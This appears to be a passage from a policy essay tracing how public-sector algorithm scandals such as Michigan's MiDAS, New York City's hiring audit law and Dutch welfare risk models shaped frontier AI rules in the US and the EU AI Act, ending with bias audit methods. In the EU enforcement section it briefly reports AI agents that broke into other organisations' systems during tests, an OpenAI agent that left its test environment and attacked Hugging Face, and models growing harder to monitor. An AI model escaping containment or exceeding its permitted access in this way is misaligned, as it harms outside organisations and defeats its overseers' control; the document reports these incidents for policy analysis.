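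San Jose also founded the GovAI Coalition in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, to help state and local governments buy AI. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) puts its membership at more than 600 public bodies. San Jose had preferred reviewing surveillance tools to banning them, and its capacity carried over when the office that did those reviews went on to organise the buying of software that includes general-purpose models.

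The coalition's main product is a form with 23 open questions for companies selling AI. Kuehnert and colleagues read 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Governments wanted evidence for assessing risk, but many companies treated the form as marketing and left out details of design and testing. The coalition mostly checked the completeness of answers rather than their accuracy. The form helped start conversations with suppliers, but a city would still have to test a chatbot to learn how often it was wrong.

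### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared what claimants reported with records from their employers. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a short multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. Anyone who did not reply within ten days could be found guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case.

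In the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants said one cause of false alarms was "income spreading". Employers reported earnings by quarter, and the software divided them evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt later did with a year's income.

Suppose Dana earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims $300 a week for the remaining eight. Her employer reports $6,500, which averages $500 a week over the 13 weeks. Dana truthfully reported no earnings while unemployed, but the software flags the $500 a week as hidden income. If the agency reclaims her whole benefit, she owes $2,400. Michigan added a penalty of four times the overpayment, so her bill is $12,000 before interest. The state collected such debts by taking wages and tax refunds.

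The penalty makes MiDAS harsher than Robodebt in one respect. An Australian in Dana's position would have received a false debt, but Michigan also accused Dana of lying, and the penalty for that made up four fifths of her bill.

The agency stopped making fully automatic findings in August 2015 and later reviewed its decisions.

| How the agency decided | Findings reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
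| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The commonly quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automatic findings. By the full review's figures, the software falsely accused about 34,000 people on its own, and there were almost 10,000 more false accusations in cases that involved an official. Those cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between the two groups doesn't cleanly measure the officials' effect, but adding a person clearly did not make the process safe.

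Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued Michigan in 2015. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process under the state constitution. Three months later, the state agreed to settle for $20 million.

This is a stronger legal result than the British visa settlement, because other people harmed by a Michigan agency can rely on it whatever software the agency uses. They could challenge a wrongful fraud finding by a language model just as they could one by MiDAS. But, like judicial review in Britain, the right cannot be used against a model's developer.

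Michigan's legislature has considered separate rules for developers in the AI Transparency Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) listed among the three most significant state bills on frontier AI. The bill's main features overlapped with those of bills in California and New York, which suggests that its drafters drew on the national debate about frontier models rather than the state's experience with MiDAS.

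### New York City's task force

New York City tried to find out what algorithms its agencies used before it regulated them. In 2017, council member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of software that made decisions about people. The council replaced his proposal with a study by a task force, which began work in May 2018.

The law gave the task force no power to demand information. Two members, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the information scholar Solon Barocas, told the council in April 2019 that the city had not given them a list of its automated systems, or even examples. The task force's report that November consisted mainly of general principles. The mayor, Bill de Blasio, appointed an officer to manage the city's algorithms, but his successor merged the office into a larger technology department in 2022. A separate law now requires agencies to report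 their algorithmic tools every year.

The yearly report did not stop the city from releasing a faulty chatbot. In October 2023, the city launched an assistant for business owners that ran on a general-purpose model supplied through Microsoft. In March 2024, Colin Lecher reported for the news site The Markup that the chatbot told employers they could take workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal in New York. A few test questions before the launch would have revealed these errors, so the failure was due more to a lack of ordinary checking than to a shortage of rare skills.

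The police have been less open to public scrutiny. In *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system*, Aronczyk (2026) reported that New York City paid for and adopted police surveillance without the public oversight that cities usually require.

### The hiring audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, concerns private employers more than the city. But it requires outside audits of algorithms, which American officials now want for frontier AI.

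An employer that uses software to screen applicants must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software advances 60 of 200 men and 24 of 120 women, the rates are 30% and 20%, and the ratio for women is 0.67. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish this result and keep using the software, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws.

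In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues measured compliance by having 155 student investigators look for audits from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because the duty applies only if software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a bad ratio can therefore avoid the duty by deciding that its software was only advisory.

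The city's enforcement did not correct this. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller published an audit of the consumer protection department that enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The department had been waiting for complaints and had received two. Complaints were a poor way to find violations because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

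The law gave a small industry of auditors some paid work and a standard calculation, which is more than most of the scandals left behind. That calculation may not be useful for overseeing frontier models, because a ratio of hiring rates doesn't measure a model's ability to hack.

### Colorado's law on important decisions

Colorado went further in 2024 with SB 24-205, the first broad state law against algorithmic discrimination. Its main sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a multistate group of legislators led by James Maroney of Connecticut. The act required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in consequential decisions, such as those on jobs, loans, housing and public services. Users also had to carry out impact assessments and offer appeals. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it but asked legislators to revise it before it took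 effect.

Colorado's work on AI policy is linked to earlier concern about government software. In 2022 the state created a task force on government use of facial recognition. In 2024 legislators converted it into an AI Impact Task Force, which studied how to revise the state's new AI act. Its new subject was discrimination in decisions, not the dangers of frontier models.

Colorado's 2024 AI act never took effect. Legislators postponed it, the AI company xAI sued in April 2026, and a replacement, SB 26-189, followed on 14 May, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower. It covers software that makes, guides or assists a consequential decision, if the output affects the result and is more than a trivial factor. Organisations must tell people that they use such software. After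 an adverse decision, they must plainly explain the software's role and let people have wrong personal data corrected.

The law covers decisions about public benefits, so these rights might have helped Dana. The explanation would have told her that software had compared her claim with her employer's report. The right to correction might not have helped, because the employer's figure of $6,500 was correct. The software drew the wrong inference from that figure, and the law excludes predictions and scores from correction. She would have depended on the law's provision for meaningful human review.

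Both sides still dispute the rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses will get the final rules only shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", a promise the Chamber considers too vague to plan around. The privacy group EPIC and two allies have asked for stronger rules.

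### California and New York regulate developers

| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main duties | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of decision software | Prevent discrimination, assess impact | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Organisations that decide with software | Notice, explanation, correction, human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |
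| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Frontier developers | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill about frontier models that would have let the state sue developers over severe harm. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, got SB 1047 through the legislature in 2024. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed it and set up the working group whose report SB 53 cites. The Carnegie Endowment observes that the next round of state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

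Assembly member Alex Bores, a former computer scientist, and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that both laws now define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident.

New York also created an office for frontier developers inside its Department of Financial Services. The department had some experience of questioning a company about an algorithm, having investigated complaints in 2019 that the Apple Card's credit limits discriminated against women. That experience alone does not show that capacity carried over to the new office, and the case concerned a bank's lending rather than a government algorithm.

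The campaign group Encode is one link between the earlier disputes and frontier AI law. Sneha Revanur founded it as Encode Justice in 2020, while still at school, to oppose Proposition 25, a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail in California with algorithmic risk scores. The group later co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that helps to draft and promote it. Revanur was a campaigner, not an official, but she and her organisation went from fighting a government algorithm to helping to write rules for frontier developers. This supports the idea that the scandals could create political backing for the later work. It does not show that SB 53 would have failed without her, because the bill had other sponsors and followed a year of publicity about SB 1047.

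### Washington's rules for its own agencies

Federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since President Trump ordered it in December 2020. In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the Biden White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It describes an unemployment fraud system, recognisably MiDAS, that took people's wages and tax refunds without letting them explain themselves.

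A year later, President Biden's executive order on AI required the budget office to write minimum practices for agencies, based partly on the *Blueprint*. The office issued them in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 but kept much of their content. Agencies must test a "high-impact" system before using it, assess its effects, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

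This is the clearest case of an American scandal leading to a rule that covers general-purpose models. An agency that used a chatbot to judge benefit claims would have to meet the same requirements as one that used a formula. But the rule covers only the agency's own use, as in Britain and the Netherlands. Biden's order also required developers to report on their most powerful models, but that requirement relied on a national security statute, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

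### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The government's testers of frontier models work at NIST, in a body founded in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, the same week that senators were trying to use broadband funding to stop states from regulating AI, as Transformer reported in *The moratorium fight continues*.

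NIST had been testing facial recognition and fingerprint software, which police and border agencies use, for about two decades. Elham Tabassi spent much of her career there on biometrics and led the agency's general framework for AI risk, then became the first chief technology officer of the institute that tests frontier models. But NIST had built up this expertise before San Francisco's ban and MiDAS, mainly because the government wanted identification systems that worked. Her career shows that testing government technology can train people to oversee frontier AI even without a scandal.

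CAISI has no statute of its own. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft published in 2026, would have given it one but could also have overridden the frontier laws in California and New York, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with each model.

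### The accord and the bills

The Trump administration spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates its change of position to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking ability. On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until a month after that.

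Under New York City's hiring audit law, employers chose and paid their own auditors, decided whether the law applied to them and rarely met an inspector. Nothing suggests that the White House looked at New York's experience, but the accord also lets companies choose and pay their own auditors. Because it is voluntary, a company that hires a lenient firm faces no penalty. The six companies that made the promise are publicly known, however, so there is no doubt about which companies it covers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

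Congress has considered stronger measures. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that the original version would override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares Trahan's revised bill with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block a dangerous model. None would override stronger state laws. Trahan's bill sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place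 government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties.

No American agency has had these powers over developers, and the immediate causes of the proposals are the events of 2026. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would let people harmed by software recover money from whoever was responsible for it, as *Bauserman* did for Michigan's claimants. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, since compensation for harm is one of the oldest ideas in law. None of the three proposals has passed, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after passage.

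## The EU AI Act: a law built for high-risk uses and extended to general-purpose models

The European Union already has powers much like those in the three American bills. Its Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate a frontier model and restrict or recall it. But the Commission's first draft, of April 2021, covered particular uses of AI, including grading, benefits and visas, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Its focus on those uses makes it look like a response to the scandals.

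### What the Commission cited in 2021

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which made the case for the draft law, gives written evidence of a link between the scandals and the Act. Its account of AI's risks to fundamental rights cites the SyRI judgment twice, the end of the British visa tool twice and the *Bridges* ruling once.

All of these citations are in footnotes, alongside a Finnish ruling on credit scoring and a Spanish system for predicting domestic violence. The same account mentions neither England's exam grades nor the childcare scandal over which the Dutch cabinet had resigned three months earlier. The Commission used the scandals to illustrate an argument it was already making.

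The European Commission had started work in 2018, when it appointed a group of 52 experts. Its White Paper on AI, published in February 2020, suggested that high-risk AI might include systems for migration and social security. This was two weeks after the SyRI judgment and six months before the exam and visa affairs. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, had already warned the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, about automated decisions on pensions, housing assistance and unemployment benefits. One of his examples was a British medical school whose admissions software had learned to discriminate against women and immigrants in the 1980s.

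The case for influence is stronger for grading, because the White Paper's examples did not include education. On 20 October 2020, two months after England's A-level results, the European Parliament passed a resolution on AI ethics that listed "grading and assessment of students" as a high-risk use. The list includes no reasons, so the timing is the only evidence that events in England influenced it.

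Amnesty International's report on the childcare scandal appeared in October 2021, too late to affect the draft but in time for the amendments. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Social Safety Net* (2021) argued that the draft was too weak, citing SyRI and an Austrian system that cut some jobseekers off from support. It also objected that most of the safeguards applied to the companies that provide welfare technology, not to the agencies that use it.

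The Commission made this choice because existing rights laws mostly bound the user of a system, although its developer might be better placed to prevent harm. But the objection was sound for the Dutch cases, in which the state was at fault. Parliament later added a requirement that agencies carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.

### The high-risk list and the software it leaves out

The final Act's list of high-risk uses covers the uses involved in nearly all the scandals. Most of the scandals happened outside the EU, so the comparison is partly hypothetical.

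| System | Matching use in the Act | Would the Act cover the software? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare risk model | Granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits | Yes, because it was self-learning |
| SyRI | The same | Unclear, because the state kept the model secret |
| Robodebt and MiDAS | The same | Probably not, because they applied fixed rules |
| England's exam grading | Evaluating learning outcomes | Doubtful, because it was a statistical formula |
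| UK visa tool | Assessing visa applicants | Doubtful, because people wrote its rules |
| Police facial recognition | Identifying people remotely by their bodies | Yes, and the Act bans most live use by police |

The doubts come from a change in the definition of AI. The 2021 draft listed techniques that counted as AI, including logic-based and statistical methods, and would have covered almost every system in the table. To avoid regulating ordinary software, legislators limited the final Act to software that infers how to produce its results, and the preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. But the Commission had noted in 2021 that most AI systems then in use were rule-based, and so were several of the systems that had caused the harm. A government could therefore repeat Robodebt in the EU today without breaching the AI Act, though it might well breach other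 laws.

The Act also preserves some secrecy. Public authorities that use high-risk systems will have to register them in an EU database. Entries for benefits systems will be public, but those for policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only officials can see. A tool like the one JCWI challenged would be listed there.

### Why a model with no fixed use did not fit

The draft classified a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker describes in the instructions and advertising. Marking school essays, for example, was on the list of high-risk uses. Before a company could sell software for that purpose, it would have to manage the software's risks, check its data, document how it works and make sure a person can oversee it.

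Suppose another company releases a language model that can mark essays, sort visa applications or find a weakness in a hospital's network, but does not say the model is for any of these uses, so under the 2021 draft it would have had no high-risk duties. If a school board used the model to mark essays, the duties would have fallen on the board or on the firm that built the marking tool. Neither could retrain the model, and they might not know what data its developer had used. Nobody would have had to check whether the model could help with a cyberattack, because no company sells a model for that purpose.

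Zuiderveen Borgesius had argued in 2018 that uses of AI are too varied for one set of rules, and preferred separate rules for each sector. The Commission's list was a compromise that let a single law treat uses differently. A general-purpose model is hard to regulate under either approach, because the same product works in every sector. The Commission could have foreseen this, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ten months before the draft.

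### The amendments of 2021 to 2023

The Council of the European Union (2021), which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise text that November. It rewrote the rules for classifying high-risk systems and added the first provision on general-purpose AI, which was an exemption. Releasing a general-purpose system would not by itself bring its maker under the law, and whoever gave the system a high-risk purpose would be responsible.

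By 6 December 2022 the governments had changed their position and wanted to apply versions of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a listed purpose, with the details to be settled later. A maker could avoid these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to have prompted the change.

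Parliament abandoned the attempt to regulate general-purpose models through their uses. Its June 2023 position placed duties directly on the developers of what it called foundation models, who would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks whatever their customers did. ChatGPT was famous by then and very probably explains much of the change. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the legal duties with codes of conduct, partly out of concern for European developers such as the French company Mistral. The deal negotiators reached in December 2023 kept legal duties, but reserved the heaviest for the most capable models and left the detail to a code of practice.

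### The chapter on general-purpose models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and give information to the authorities and to companies that build on it. Providers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce any risk of large-scale harm, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

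The Act, whose current text is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. For a language model, a common estimate of that number is:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens, the pieces of text it is trained on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold. If the developer doubles the amount of text, the total rises to 1.2 × 10^25 and the extra duties apply. That is still far below California's threshold of 10^26.

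Regulators can apply this test before anyone has used the model, which they could not do with a list of uses. But the test measures the effort that went into a model, not how dangerous it is. The law therefore lets a provider argue that its model does not belong in the group, and lets the Commission add a smaller model that does.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

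The two halves of the law now have little in common.

| | High-risk uses | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A listed use | A wide range of abilities, with more duties above 10^25 operations |
| Who has the duties | Makers of the tool and organisations that use it | The company that provides the model |
| Who enforces them | Mainly national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |
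| When they apply | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses | Since 2 August 2025 for new models |

The AI Office could not enforce the general-purpose duties until a year after they began. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), it covers how providers must grant access to a model, how the Commission selects outside experts and how a company can answer accusations before any fine.

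### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The first requests for information went to more than 30 companies and dealt mostly with safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Such requests come before any formal investigation.

The Commission's tone soon hardened. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall a model. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission had not previously raised a recall over specific incidents. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already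 provided documents voluntarily, but the Office found the documents insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

The Commission sent a second round of questions in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By early December it had announced no compulsory evaluation, fine or recall.

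It may not have the authority to go much further in these cases. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release, and lawyers quoted by Constantin's outlet argue that it therefore does not cover the incidents. The exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI never meant its agent to leave the test environment. A company would find it harder to rely on the exemption if the model was already on sale in Europe. The Commission declined to say which versions were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

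Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 employees in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that with so few people working on enforcement, the Office should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models.

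Even so, this is far more staff than the original bill provided for. A financial statement attached to the 2021 draft, which EU Monitor reproduces, estimated that the Commission would need five people to organise meetings, draft reports, update the high-risk list and deal with national authorities. The Office's 145 people also do other work, such as promoting AI, but its safety team alone is more than seven times as large as the staff planned in 2021. The Commission needed that team because of the general-purpose chapter, not the high-risk list.

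The team still depends heavily on what companies choose to report. In November three campaign groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complained to EU leaders that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing use and test results itself.

### The delay of the high-risk rules

The rules for listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Grading, benefits and migration systems now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

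The postponement includes the fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, companies that provide public services such as transport or health care, and some lenders and insurers will have to do this assessment before they use a high-risk system. They will have to describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups of people it may affect and how it could harm them. They will also have to explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

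Like those in the Dutch IAMA, these questions could expose a flaw such as the use of nationality in the childcare model. But an organisation only has to notify the supervisor of its assessment and doesn't need approval, so a determined agency could describe the harm accurately and carry on.

The Dutch scandals may have helped to inspire the assessment. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a report on how to apply it, uses SyRI as an example of the harm it should prevent. But that report came out after the Act passed, and the Commission noted in its own impact assessment that Canada had required a similar assessment since April 2020. The Commission published a draft template for the EU assessment in November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. Monterie reports that the Dutch data protection regulator has already invited organisations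 to practise in a pilot.

European politicians postponed the rules closest to the scandals but left the general-purpose duties in force, despite the Trump administration's hostility to EU regulation of American technology companies. The delay could suggest that they care more about rogue models than about benefit claimants. The law that delayed those rules also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

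There are more ordinary explanations too. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and some countries had not appointed the authorities to enforce the rules. The high-risk rules affect thousands of companies and public bodies, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and they already had a code to follow. The general-purpose duties had applied for almost a year, so postponing them would have meant suspending rules that companies were following.

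The summer's incidents cannot explain the choice, because the European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2026) settled their positions on 16 and 29 June, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may have had some influence.

The high-risk rules still have enough support that nobody repealed them, and the Omnibus even banned more practices and made it easier to use personal data to check systems for bias. But that support was too weak to prevent a delay. The delay hurts benefit claimants and visa applicants most, and they have much less influence in Brussels than companies do. Some of them may wait longer than 16 months, because the Act as passed in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

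### Did the scandals help or get in the way?

The EU seems to have benefited from having a bill it could amend quickly when ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators agreed on the general-purpose chapter just over a year after ChatGPT's release, while Britain still has no comparable law. The favourable account credits the scandals with giving the EU that bill, but this is doubtful, because the Commission began its work before they became prominent and would very probably have proposed a law without them.

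The AI Act entered into force 53 months after the White Paper. A new law that started when ChatGPT came out and moved at the same speed would take effect in spring 2027. With the same two-year wait for enforcement, the AI Office would get its powers in 2029, almost three years later than under the AI Act. This rough estimate of the time saved is close to an upper limit, because a short bill on frontier models alone could move faster. California's governor signed SB 53 only a year after vetoing SB 1047.

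The AI Act's structure came from the EU's product safety law, which requires makers of goods such as machinery to check them before sale. The scandals influenced which uses went on the Act's high-risk list, but not the decision to have a list, so the unfavourable account is wrong that they tied the EU to this structure. It is right that legislators had to work around the structure to cover general-purpose models. The governments' first two attempts, in 2021 and 2022, still depended on how somebody might use a model. Legislators eventually added a separate chapter with its own enforcer and its own test for when it applies.

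Product safety law suits frontier models much better than judicial review does, because it requires checks before release and applies them to the manufacturer. Courts dealt with SyRI and the South Wales cameras only after officials had used them on people. The weakness of product law is that most duties begin when a product goes on the market. That would have been early enough for the exam algorithm, which harmed nobody until Ofqual issued the grades, but too late for OpenAI's agent, which attacked Hugging Face during a test.

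The AI Act counts as carry-over because legislators extended a law on automated decisions to general-purpose models. The scandals deserve only a small part of the credit, for a few footnotes in 2021 and possibly for the inclusion of grading and the impact assessment. The general-purpose chapter comes closest to the scandals' subject where it includes threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks. If benefits agencies in several countries relied on one model that treated immigrants unfairly, the AI Office could use that provision to question the model's developer, while national authorities could question the agencies.

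## Which audit methods carry over to general-purpose models

Somebody would have to measure a model's unfairness to immigrants before the AI Office could question its developer about it. Auditors know how to do this for a welfare fraud model, and they got plenty of practice from the Dutch scandals, but only part of what they learned works on a language model that summarises case files.

### How a bias audit works

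Amsterdam's Smart Check was a machine learning model that selected welfare applications for investigation. A flagged applicant might have to hand over bank statements or receive a home visit, even if the application was correct. Lighthouse Reports obtained figures comparing the first version's choices with the judgement of human investigators. The figures below are scaled to 1,000 applicants in each group.

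| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| How many did the model flag? | 346 of 1,000 (35%) | 530 of 1,000 (53%) |
| How many did it flag wrongly? | 137 of 1,000 (14%) | 177 of 1,000 (18%) |
| Of those with nothing wrong, how many did it flag? | 137 of 530 (26%) | 177 of 403 (44%) |
| Of those it flagged, how many had nothing wrong? | 137 of 346 (40%) | 177 of 530 (33%) |

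The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the measures in the first three rows, but unfair to Dutch applicants by the measure in the last row, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

Both readings are correct. In these figures, 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones needed investigation, and one equation shows why that matters:

f = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × h

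Here b is the share of a group whose applications have a real problem, w is the share of flags that are wrong, h is the share of real problems that the model catches, and f is the share of blameless applicants it flags. If b differs between two groups and the model has the same w and h for both, then f must also differ, unless the model makes no mistakes.

An auditor therefore cannot certify a model as fair in every sense, so somebody has to choose which rate matters. Amsterdam chose the second row because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. New York City's hiring audits use only the first row, the only one that doesn't require knowing who deserved to be selected. Amsterdam admitted that its investigators' labels were partly subjective.

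### The Court of Audit's nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the government's spending and performance, wrote a set of basic requirements for algorithms in 2021 that covers more than bias, because the government had none. Its *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) applied them to nine algorithms, each from a different organisation, which the auditors chose after a risk analysis. Three met the requirements, according to its *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022).

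| What the algorithm did | Result | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Decided whether people were medically fit to drive | Passed | |
| Matched traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Passed | |
| Checked benefit payments | Passed | |
| Forecast crime for the police | Failed | No check for bias |
| Judged passport photographs | Failed | Agency could not verify the results itself |
| Checked whether foreigners had already registered | Failed | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
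| Assessed housing benefit | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Assessed pandemic support for businesses | Failed | Weak IT controls |
| Assessed state pension applications | Failed | Weak IT controls |

Many of the problems were mundane. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. An auditor could ask an agency that uses a language model the same question about who has access. The passport office depended on an outside company's software that it could not check, which is also a familiar problem with general-purpose models.

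The requirements were first applied to easy cases. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) notes that the algorithms its auditors examined that year "were not black boxes". *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), a much broader survey by the court, counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, which said they had not weighed the risks of more than half of them. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. A survey like this can identify systems that nobody has assessed, but it can't replace assessing them.

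### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. The model drew on 315 pieces of information, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city investigated the people with the highest scores, an average of 1,000 each year.

Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting hold of the model. The city refused to release the model's training data, then accidentally disclosed it in the code behind some charts.

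The journalists first compared the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. Then they made two copies of the data, listing everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and kept all other details the same. Any difference in scores between the copies had to come from the model's treatment of gender.

In the second test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be among the riskiest tenth, and people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents were heavily over-represented among the real high scorers, but only slightly over-represented in the second test, when parenthood was the only thing that changed. Most of their disadvantage therefore came from circumstances that often come with having children.

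The journalists never learned who had broken the rules, so they could fill in only the first row of a table like Amsterdam's. They could show that the model rated women as riskier, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. The city's evaluation found the model 50% better than picking people at random. Random checks found a breach in about 21% of cases, so the model would have been right about roughly one person in three.

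Rotterdam's code included a script to test for such differences between groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the city paused the system in 2021 after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results. Some later accounts credit journalists with ending the system, but the journalists received the model a year after the pause.

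### Amsterdam's careful pilot

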